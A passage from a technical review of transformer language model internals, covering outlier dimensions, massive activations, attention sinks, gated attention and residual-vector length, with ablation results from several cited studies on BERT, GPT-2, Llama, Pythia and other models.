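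Timkey and van Schijndel tested this remedy against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising brought the models' scores closer to the ratings in every layer except the early layers of BERT. After standardising, scores from the last layers matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, so the last layers retain information about word meaning that earlier researchers, using raw similarities, had concluded was lost. Subtracting the mean without rescaling improved the scores little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a great deal.

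Standardising has a drawback that follows from the rotation argument. It makes similarity scores depend on the basis, whereas rotating a model's residual stream leaves every raw cosine similarity unchanged. The rotated XLNet would have no dominant coordinate, but its random tokens would still have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in layer 11, because the distortion comes from a direction, regardless of the coordinates used. Standardising works well here because training happened to align the outliers with single coordinates. Another drawback is that it gives equal weight to all coordinates, including any that the rest of the model barely uses.

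How much this matters depends on the model and the measurement. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension holds 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the model, with an average of about 9%. The calculation subtracts the mean first, so these shares exclude the effect of a large constant value. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures how three small language models represent parts of speech, and its results barely change with rescaling.

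Researchers still commonly compare texts by averaging each text's token vectors and taking the cosine similarity of the averages. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that this similarity rises with the length of the texts. Averaging preserves whatever all the token vectors have in common, while the parts specific to each token partly cancel. If the common part has a squared length of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, with a squared length of 4, two texts of n tokens have an expected similarity of about 1/(1 + 4/n), which is 0.2 for single tokens, 0.5 for four tokens and 0.96 for a hundred. According to the paper, this can distort comparisons between languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

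### Removing outlier dimensions from a model

To test how individual coordinates affect predictions, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and compared the model's word probabilities with the originals over 10,000 predictions. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the similarity score would suggest.

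A coordinate with a value of 180 can have little effect on the output because its effect also depends on the unembedding matrix. In the final layer, the coordinate adds its value times that token's entry in the matrix to each token's logit. If those entries are all close to zero, the logits barely change. If they are all about equal, every logit shifts by about the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift.

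In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, so zeroing a coordinate's gain and offset disables it, making it zero in the layer's output. They searched for coordinates whose gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers, and found two in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381. Disabling both in all 12 layers changes just 48 individual weights out of 110 million, but it raised BERT's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, where they used a looser threshold and again found two, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling the same number of random coordinates gave average losses over 1,000 draws of 2.31 for BERT and 2.00 for RoBERTa.

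The damage carried over to BERT models fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular language tasks. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task, while removing random pairs lowered them by about one point at most. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing random coordinates made no difference.

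Size alone did not identify the weights whose removal does the most harm. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT, together with their offsets, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest offsets with their gains raised it to 3.42, while disabling the same number of weights at two fixed positions raised it to 4.53. Puccetti and colleagues also found that some coordinates passed the size test but did little harm when removed, so they added a minimum amount of damage to their definition of an outlier dimension. Under that definition, removing an outlier dimension always hurts the model.

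*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on GPT-style models with up to 13 billion parameters. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. No model had more than seven outlier dimensions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions.

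Setting these dimensions to zero throughout the model raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. In a separate test, Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the outliers at the input of each attention block but passed the original attention weights on to later layers to keep errors from building up. The largest attention weight fell on average from about 40% to about 20%, while zeroing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3%.

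The random controls in these experiments match the number of coordinates zeroed but not the size of the change. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the most common outlier lay between −63 and −45 half the time, while ordinary dimensions usually stayed within 3.5 of zero. Zeroing the outlier therefore moves the vector much further than zeroing an ordinary dimension. A fairer control would move the vector equally far in a random direction. Researchers have also tested massive activations by replacing them with their means. Doing the same for each outlier dimension would show whether the model depends on the variation in its value or only on its usual level.

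### Why the ablation results differ

Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from one late layer, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues removed several from every layer. The results agree where the designs overlap. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outliers in the last layer alone did no harm, and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. A coordinate can affect many blocks in the earlier layers but have little effect in the last one.

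Neither set of results changes the conclusion about cosine similarity, because a coordinate's contribution to the score depends only on its values. A value of 180 dominates the score whether or not later weights use it, but the coordinate's effect on the model's output depends on those weights. Researchers can therefore safely exclude a coordinate that distorts the similarity calculation, but removing it from the model may severely impair performance.

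A pretrained model can also depend on outliers that it doesn't need for the task it is later fine-tuned on. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning BERT rather than after, it learned the tasks almost as well as usual, losing at most 2.9 points.

### Constant values that do a job

A coordinate that is always large can still set the scale of the others through normalisation. If one coordinate in a 1,280-coordinate residual vector is 60 and the rest are 1 or −1, RMSNorm shrinks the rest to about 0.51 in magnitude. Setting the 60 to zero nearly doubles their size in the next block's input.

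In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this rescaling is the main function of outlier dimensions. They found such dimensions in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model they trained, dimension 304 was large for all tokens, but its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most gains stayed near 1. With that gain, the 60 in the example would enter the next block as 0.12, so the coordinate would strongly affect the scale of the others but pass on almost none of its own value.

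Qiu and colleagues' training experiments support this account. They used a 2-billion-parameter design with gated attention, which suppresses massive activations and leaves mainly ordinary outlier dimensions. Capping every residual value at 10 raised the loss slightly, from 1.957 to 1.960. Adding a small learned gate after each normalisation step instead reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and improved the loss to 1.951. Models seem to benefit from being able to rescale their activations, and a large coordinate is only one way to do it. They leave open why the rescaling helps. Their account also fits the earlier finding that models trained without outliers can predict text equally well.

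Outliers in the last layer can have a more direct effect. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the final vector, which the unembedding multiplies, in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and compared its predicted next token with the actual one. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median absolute value was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. The table shows the effect of zeroing them in six of the models. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

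| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
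| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Without its outliers, Pythia predicts a wider range of words, but less accurately. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers and zeroed the other 5,084 dimensions, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was correct 4.7% of the time. The outliers push the model towards common words, which is a sensible default when it has no information about the context.

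Pythia's outlier dimensions raise the logits of common words by about the same amount even when a rarer word is right. Macocco and colleagues split each logit into the part from the outliers and the part from all other dimensions, and looked at passages where Pythia predicts "States". The outliers still added about 5 to the logit for "the", roughly as much as they add when Pythia predicts "the". "States" had the higher total logit because the other dimensions favoured it by more than the outliers favoured "the".

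This explanation fits five of the eight models. In OPT and Gemma, the outliers' contributions to the logits roughly cancel, and removing them costs almost no accuracy. In StableLM, removing them does great damage but makes the predictions less varied, so they must have a different function there. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT also predicts common words more often without its outliers, the reverse of the result in Pythia. But they disabled the dimensions in every layer, and BERT is trained to fill in masked words, so the two experiments may be measuring different functions. They also found that the size of BERT's outliers correlates with how common the input token is. Word frequency cannot fully explain high cosine similarity, though. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) also reports it in speech models and in models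 that read text character by character.

### Task information in a single coordinate

Some large coordinates carry information about the particular input. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks. In each fine-tuned model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance across sentences and chose a cut-off, giving sentences above it one label and sentences below it the other. They then compared this rule with the full model on new sentences.

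For GPT-2, the single-coordinate rule averaged 79.7% across the tasks, against 81.9% for the whole model. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the rule scored 91.7% and the whole model 91.8%. For BERT, the rule averaged 69.4% against 83.6%. For Pythia 410M, the rule matched the whole model's 91.4% on one task but scored 47.7% against 71.9% on another.

These results are compatible with the account of outliers as constants, because Rudman and colleagues looked for dimensions with high variance, whereas Macocco and colleagues looked for a high median. A coordinate that is always close to 58 has a high median but little variance, and no cut-off on it could separate positive reviews from negative ones. A coordinate that swings between −30 and 30 according to the label would be ideal for Rudman and colleagues' rule, even though its average is zero.

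Fine-tuning may create some of the link between variance and accuracy. It trains the model to separate two classes, and moving the classes apart along a coordinate raises that coordinate's variance. But in GPT-2, the three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the task information ended up in dimensions that were already large.

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value of a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions", which is a causal claim. Their cut-off is a probe with one input, so it shows that the label can be read from that dimension. The same label may also be readable from many other dimensions. In BERT, the dimension with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.6% of the full model's performance on a task where the top one fell far short. Patching only the outlier dimension's value from a positive review into a negative one would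 test the causal claim directly.

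## Massive activations: huge values that behave as constants

An outlier dimension is large at most tokens. Many language models also contain a few far larger values that occur at only one or two tokens in a text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named these values massive activations. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the four largest residual magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2.

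In Llama 2 7B, massive activations always lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token, whatever it is, and at the first full stop or line break. A text with no full stop or line break has only two massive activations. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, they reach 7,100 and also occur at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

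Massive activations can occur outside outlier dimensions. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied Dettmers and colleagues' criteria for outlier dimensions to the two Llama models and found 10 in the smaller and 25 in the larger, none of which contained a massive activation. Averaging over tokens can hide massive activations. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a coordinate that is 2,600 at the first token and 0.2 everywhere else averages only about 0.8.

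### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested what the massive activations do in Llama 2 7B by changing them only in the output of layer 2, where they first appear, and then running the rest of the model as usual. (A layer here is an attention block followed by an MLP block.) The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

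| Change to the massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations made the model useless on these tests. Guessing would score about 40%, since three of the tests offer two options and the other two mostly offer four. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

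That last comparison has the same weakness as the random controls for outlier dimensions, since changing 0.2 to zero barely changes the residual vector. Setting the massive activations to their mean is more informative. The largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so fixing it at its mean typically shifts it by hundreds of times the median activation magnitude, yet the model's performance stayed the same.

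Fixing the massive activations at their means removes any information their sizes could carry about a particular text, but the model still predicts just as well. Zeroing them shows that the trained model needs large values in those places. These results indicate that the values act as a constant, like the fixed offset that many network layers add to their output.

The experiment changes the values but not their locations, so it doesn't rule out that the locations carry information. The first full stop comes at a different place in each text, and later blocks might use the spike there to locate it. The collapse after zeroing shows that this model learned to rely on the constant, but not that every language model needs one.

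Zeroing massive activations is so disruptive because they set the scale of the other coordinates through normalisation, as outlier dimensions do, but far more strongly. Suppose a residual vector has 4,096 coordinates, with values of 2,400 and 1,200 in two of them and a root mean square of 0.4 across the rest. Setting the two large values to zero makes every other coordinate about a hundred times larger in the next block's input. That input is unlike anything the block received at that token during training, and every later token can attend to the result.

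Some image models behave the same way. In CLIP, which matches images to text, zeroing the two largest activations greatly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their means made almost no difference. Some versions of DINOv2, another image model, have extra tokens called registers, which earlier researchers thought might collect information about the whole image. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced every register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

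### Models that lose little when the spikes are removed

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran the zeroing test on only two language models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on many more, and the results varied widely. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
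|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

All of these models have activations that meet the same definition of "massive", but the effect of zeroing them ranges from harmless to ruinous, so size alone does not predict it. Model family does not predict it either, since zeroing raised perplexity from 8.05 to 102 in Gemma 2 2B but had little effect in Gemma 2 9B. Setting the activations to their means did little or no harm in every model, so they seem to be constants even where zeroing them is harmless.

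Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to distinguish models that are harmed by removing massive activations from models that aren't. Removal tended to do more damage in models where the activations appear abruptly in early layers, stay level and then vanish abruptly near the end, but Gemma 7B was an exception. They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, which normalises each block's output instead of its input.

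Whether a model shows massive activations can also depend on how the researcher prepares the text. Many models expect a special marker at the start of every text, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues left out by default. Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only with the marker, and they also predict text better with it. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in some models, so the usual description of where they occur does not hold for every model.

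### How early blocks create a spike and late blocks cancel it

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the spikes block by block in the Llama and Qwen families. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks, an MLP, adds the extreme values to the residual stream. Most later blocks add values hundreds of times smaller to those coordinates, so the spike stays roughly constant. Block 62 then adds values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign, which brings the vector back to a normal scale before the model predicts a token.

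An MLP block can produce such large values because each neuron in these models multiplies two dot products. The non-linear function applied to one of them, SiLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero. In the neurons that build the spike, both input vectors point along almost the same direction s. For a normalised input h, the block's output in a spike coordinate k is then roughly

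λₖ (s · h)²,

where the weights determine the constant λₖ. Because of the square, a token whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with s gets an output 256 times as large as a token with a similarity of 0.05. The direction s is nearly the same for all the spike coordinates, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

The first token matches this direction because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head, so each attention block applies a fixed matrix to it, whatever the text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that this pushes almost any token in that position towards s. When they put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens first, 99.65% produced a spike. Something similar happens to full stops and line breaks because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

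Normalisation then makes the different spike tokens look alike. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, spikes of 2,400 and 1,200 become about 57 and 29, and everything else shrinks almost to zero. Spikes of 800 and 400 also become about 57 and 29. The next attention block therefore receives nearly the same sparse vector for the first word and for a later full stop, even though the tokens have different meanings and their original spikes differ threefold.

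In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find that the spikes start abruptly, in layer 7 of Qwen3 4B. They attribute part of the amplification to the normalisation step just before the MLP block. The largest gains in this step fall on coordinates that are already prominent at the first token, so it magnifies that token much more than the others. Their claim that the spikes originate in a single layer is slightly too strong, because Shangwen Sun and colleagues found two blocks in neighbouring layers that add to the spike in Qwen 2.5 7B.

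In Llama 3.2 1B, a large value in one input coordinate of an MLP block can trigger massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined the normalised input to the block that produces them. At the first token, coordinate 894 was 8.8, all the others were below 2 in absolute value, and the block output values of about 400. When they fed the block random numbers and moved the largest to coordinate 894, the block again produced massive activations. Moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not have this effect. They found such a trigger coordinate in all six models they examined, though in some the value has to be strongly negative.

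Mao and colleagues dispute an assumption in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' derivation, that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged at spike tokens. This was roughly true in only one of the six models, Llama 2 7B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's inputs and outputs was 0.23.

The quadratic growth does not depend on that assumption. Suppose the trigger coordinate has a large positive value x, and a neuron's two input vectors have weights a and b on that coordinate. If a is positive, the neuron's activation is about ax · bx, which grows with x². If a is negative, SiLU makes the activation close to zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single neuron supplies nearly all of the quadratic term, and its output vector has the same pattern of large and small coordinates as the spike.

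### How the spikes grow during training

Which coordinates spike is largely an accident of training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia 410M that started from different random seeds. No two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates at the sink token. In the run the paper followed in detail, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Coordinate 1415 in Llama 2 7B therefore probably has no special meaning, and a retrained copy of the model would likely use a different one.

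The final size of a spike depends partly on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In a 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation's peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that turning weight decay off raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4. McClendon and colleagues also found that Adam's separate scaling of each weight's step, which helps align large values with single coordinates, keeps those coordinates large despite the decay.

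McClendon and colleagues tested a theory by Chen, Lin and Yao about why training might favour large values. During training, gradients flow back to the first token from all the later tokens that attend heavily to it, and their sum can be very large. Normalisation divides this sum by the root mean square of the first token's residual vector, so large values in that vector reduce it.

When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, as the theory predicts. But removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. In that small model, the gradient depended on the length of the whole vector, and the largest coordinate was one of many that contributed to that length.

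In Pythia 410M, the top three coordinates made up 55% of the vector's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the token by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. A researcher who tested them one by one would conclude that none mattered much.

### Attention sinks

The tokens with massive activations usually receive a lot of attention. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, most attention goes to the two spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, immediately after the spikes appear.

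Attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight, even when no earlier token is relevant. It can instead put most of its weight on one harmless token. If the first token's score is 4 and nine other tokens each score 0, the softmax gives the first token e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86%, of the weight.

A head computes each score as the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the token it may attend to. After normalisation, spike tokens are nearly identical, so their keys are too. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this fixed key than to other tokens' keys. The spike token therefore gets a high score in almost any text.

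Mao and colleagues tested the link between spikes and sinks by changing coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences. Without this change, the first token received an average of 89% of the attention in the next layer. When they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, the spikes disappeared and the share fell to about 46%, part of which is unavoidable because the first token always gives itself all of its attention. At every setting from −2.5 upwards, including zero, the share stayed near 89%. The sink therefore doesn't need a large positive value in coordinate 894, and an experimenter who only zeroed the coordinate would have missed its influence.

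### High attention weight with little information

A head's output also depends on the vectors it averages, so a high attention weight need not mean that much information moves. The output for token i is

αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙ f(xₙ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the width of the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the whole product, α f(x). If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4, over four times as much.

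They applied this measure to BERT, which gives high attention weights to full stops, commas and the special markers that begin and separate passages. These tokens contributed little once the measure accounted for vector length. For the separator marker, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that attended to it strongly tended to give it a short vector. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero. This supports Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that BERT's heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to add.

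Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, although the attention weights on common words were no lower. In a German-to-English translation model, the vector lengths matched human judgements of which German and English words correspond more closely than the attention weights alone did.

Vector length is still a magnitude, though, and a long vector can be as uninformative as a short one if it never changes. Mingjie Sun and colleagues isolated the contribution of the spike tokens in Llama 2 7B and found that it was nearly the same for every token that attended to them, and very similar across texts, so the head was adding an essentially fixed vector. Measuring the length of α f(x) would show how far that vector moves the residual stream, but only a comparison across texts shows that it gives later blocks almost no information about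 the input.

### Separating sinks from spikes

Spikes and sinks usually occur at the same tokens. To test whether a model can have one without the other, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how many heads attend strongly to the first token.

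| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Calculate the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Multiply each head's output by a gate that depends on the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
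| Multiply each head's output by a gate that is the same for every token | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Changing the normalisation greatly reduced the spikes but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with a long context made sinks much rarer but the largest activation ten times larger. Each can therefore exist largely without the other. In ordinary pre-norm models, the spike is a convenient way to give a token a fixed, recognisable key, but models can do this in other ways.

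The MLP block is not essential either. A model with only attention blocks still had a sink ratio of 73.9% and a largest activation of 637. Its spikes built up over several layers instead of in one step.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. This fits the experiment with long contexts, where the training loss excluded predictions from roughly the first thousand tokens. Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit, that attending to the first token keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending too much over many layers. The two explanations are compatible because in both, a head that attends to a sink adds little from the other tokens.

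### Adding a gate to attention

A gate gives an attention head a direct way to add almost nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's normalised residual vector. If these numbers are close to zero, the head's output nearly vanishes, whichever tokens it attends to. With gating, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 from 83% to 4%.

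The gate also improved performance in a model with 15 billion parameters, reducing perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raising accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Using the same number of extra weights for more attention heads reduced perplexity only to 5.95.

Most of this improvement probably does not come from removing the sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point to another version from the same experiments, in which all heads shared one set of gate values. It left 30.1% of attention on the first token but still kept about 85% of the gain, with a perplexity of 5.80. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the extra non-linear step that the gate adds between two matrices.

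In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied a gated model with about a billion parameters and found that the gate's effect was more selective than shrinking everything a head produces. After standardising each coordinate, they compared how much of the variation along different patterns of tokens remained after the gate. Patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their variation, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5%. Replacing each head's gate values with their average removed most of the difference. The gate also reduced the gradients flowing back to the first token, which is consistent with the theory that spikes protect that token from large gradients.

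Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both use this kind of gate, but its effect may depend on model size. When Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about a million parameters each, the gate did not reproduce the published reduction in sinks. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from the same architecture, which supports the view that sinks depend on what a model learns to predict as well as on its architecture.

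### Removing spikes and sinks without losing performance

Mingjie Sun and colleagues tried to make massive activations unnecessary by giving each attention head one extra key vector and one extra value vector, both fixed after training. A head could then attend to this constant pair instead of a token from the text. A small GPT-2 model trained this way had no massive activations and reached the same loss as the standard version. The modified softmax in Kaul and colleagues' experiments is a special case of this method, in which the extra score is always 0 and the extra value vector is zero.

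Owen and colleagues confirmed that the extra vectors removed the spikes in GPT-2, though the model did worse than the standard version on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, throughout training. The vectors did not remove the spikes in a larger Llama model with a billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. Adding a method that rescales the weights to control their variance lowered it to 158, and average accuracy on several tests rose from 50.3% to 52.0%. Rescaling alone gave 52.5%, so the accuracy gain came from the rescaling rather than the extra vectors. Attention remained concentrated on a few positions under every method they tried, including those that removed the spikes.

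These results concern models trained from the start with a different design. Removing a sink from a finished model is much riskier. Shi and colleagues took a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and zeroed some of the first token's coordinates in the input to each attention block from layer 7 onwards. They chose the coordinates with the largest normalisation gains. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9%, but zeroing all the coordinates cut it to 37.9%.

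Shi and colleagues conclude that weakening a sink is better than removing it. But their fine-tuning results suggest that much of the damage comes from removing it without letting the model adjust. When they fine-tuned Qwen3 4B with all of those coordinates masked throughout, average accuracy was 62.2%, only about two points below the ordinary fine-tuned model.

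## The length of the residual vector: what layer normalisation discards and what it uses

At the few tokens where massive activations occur, they account for almost all of the residual vector's length. Normalisation removes the length of every token's vector from each block's input, but length still affects the model's output. The residual stream keeps it, and it determines how far each later block can change the vector's direction. Some neurons in the last layer affect the output mainly by making the vector longer.

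### How a long vector dilutes later updates

Multiplying a residual vector h by a positive number a also multiplies the divisor in either kind of normalisation by a, so the result stays the same:

norm(ah) = norm(h).

(Real implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but it only matters for vectors close to zero.) The next block therefore receives the same input as before and produces the same output, F(norm(h)). However, it adds this output to a vector that is a times as long:

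ah + F(norm(h)) = a · (h + F(norm(h)) / a).

The next normalisation step removes the factor *a* in front of the bracket, leaving the original vector plus the update divided by *a*. The same reasoning applies to each later block. Multiplying a token's vector partway through the model by *a* therefore has exactly the same effect on the logits as dividing everything that later blocks add to that token by *a*. Rescaling the vector after the last block has no effect, because no later block adds to it.

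Suppose a vector has length 20 and the next block adds an update of length 2 at right angles to it. The update turns the vector by 5.7 degrees. The same update would turn a vector of length 40 by only 2.9 degrees and one of length 10 by 11.3 degrees. An update of length 2 that points along the original vector lengthens it to 22 without turning it. Layer normalisation removes the added length from the next block's input, but every later update then has about 9% less effect on the vector's direction.

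Raw update sizes from different layers or tokens are not directly comparable. An update of length 6 turns a vector of length 300 by at most 1.1 degrees, while an update of length 2 can turn a vector of length 20 by up to 5.7 degrees. Researchers should at least divide each update's length by the length of the vector it is added to. This matters most at tokens with massive activations, where an ordinary update barely turns the vector.

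### Growth with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the residual vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it nearly five times as long. An update that was 5% of the vector's length at layer 5 would be only about 1% at layer 41 if no later block reinforced it. Many other models have long stretches of similar growth, though in some of EleutherAI's models the vector also shrinks in places.

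Much of this growth seems to be built into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the matrices that attention heads use to move information grow at about the same rate as the stream. The outputs of MLP blocks in layers 30 to 43 also grow at this rate when the inputs are random vectors of a fixed size. A neuron in layer 40 may therefore write a much larger vector than one in layer 10 only because outputs in layer 40 are generally larger.

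An early contribution may fade more slowly than the 1% figure suggests. An update at right angles to the stream would need to be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%. The updates in GPT-2 XL are shorter than that, so they must point partly along the existing vector. Later blocks may therefore be strengthening some of what earlier blocks wrote.

One proposed reason for the growth is that blocks have difficulty erasing information. To remove a component of length 3, a block must write a vector of length 3 in the opposite direction. But the block receives only the normalised stream, in which a component of length 3 in a vector of length 20 looks the same as one of length 6 in a vector of length 40. It may be easier to write new information at a slightly larger size and let the old information shrink in comparison. This is still a hypothesis, but the behaviour of massive activations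 fits it. Late blocks cancel the spike at the first token, where the vector is nearly the same in every text, so its scale is predictable.

Within a single layer, length varies much less. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) notes that the standard deviation of GPT-2's residual vector varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at the marker that separates texts. Guda finds similarly small variation in length in larger models from several families, and concludes that residual vectors differ mainly in direction.

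### Changing length and direction by the same amount

To compare the effects of length and direction, an experimenter has to change both by the same amount. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did this in Pythia 410M, a 24-layer model whose residual vectors have a typical length of 15 to 25 in the layers they studied. They moved each vector a fixed distance δ in one of two ways. A length change multiplied the vector by 1 + δ/|h| or 1 − δ/|h|, chosen at random. A direction change kept the length and rotated the vector towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

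θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2|h|²)).

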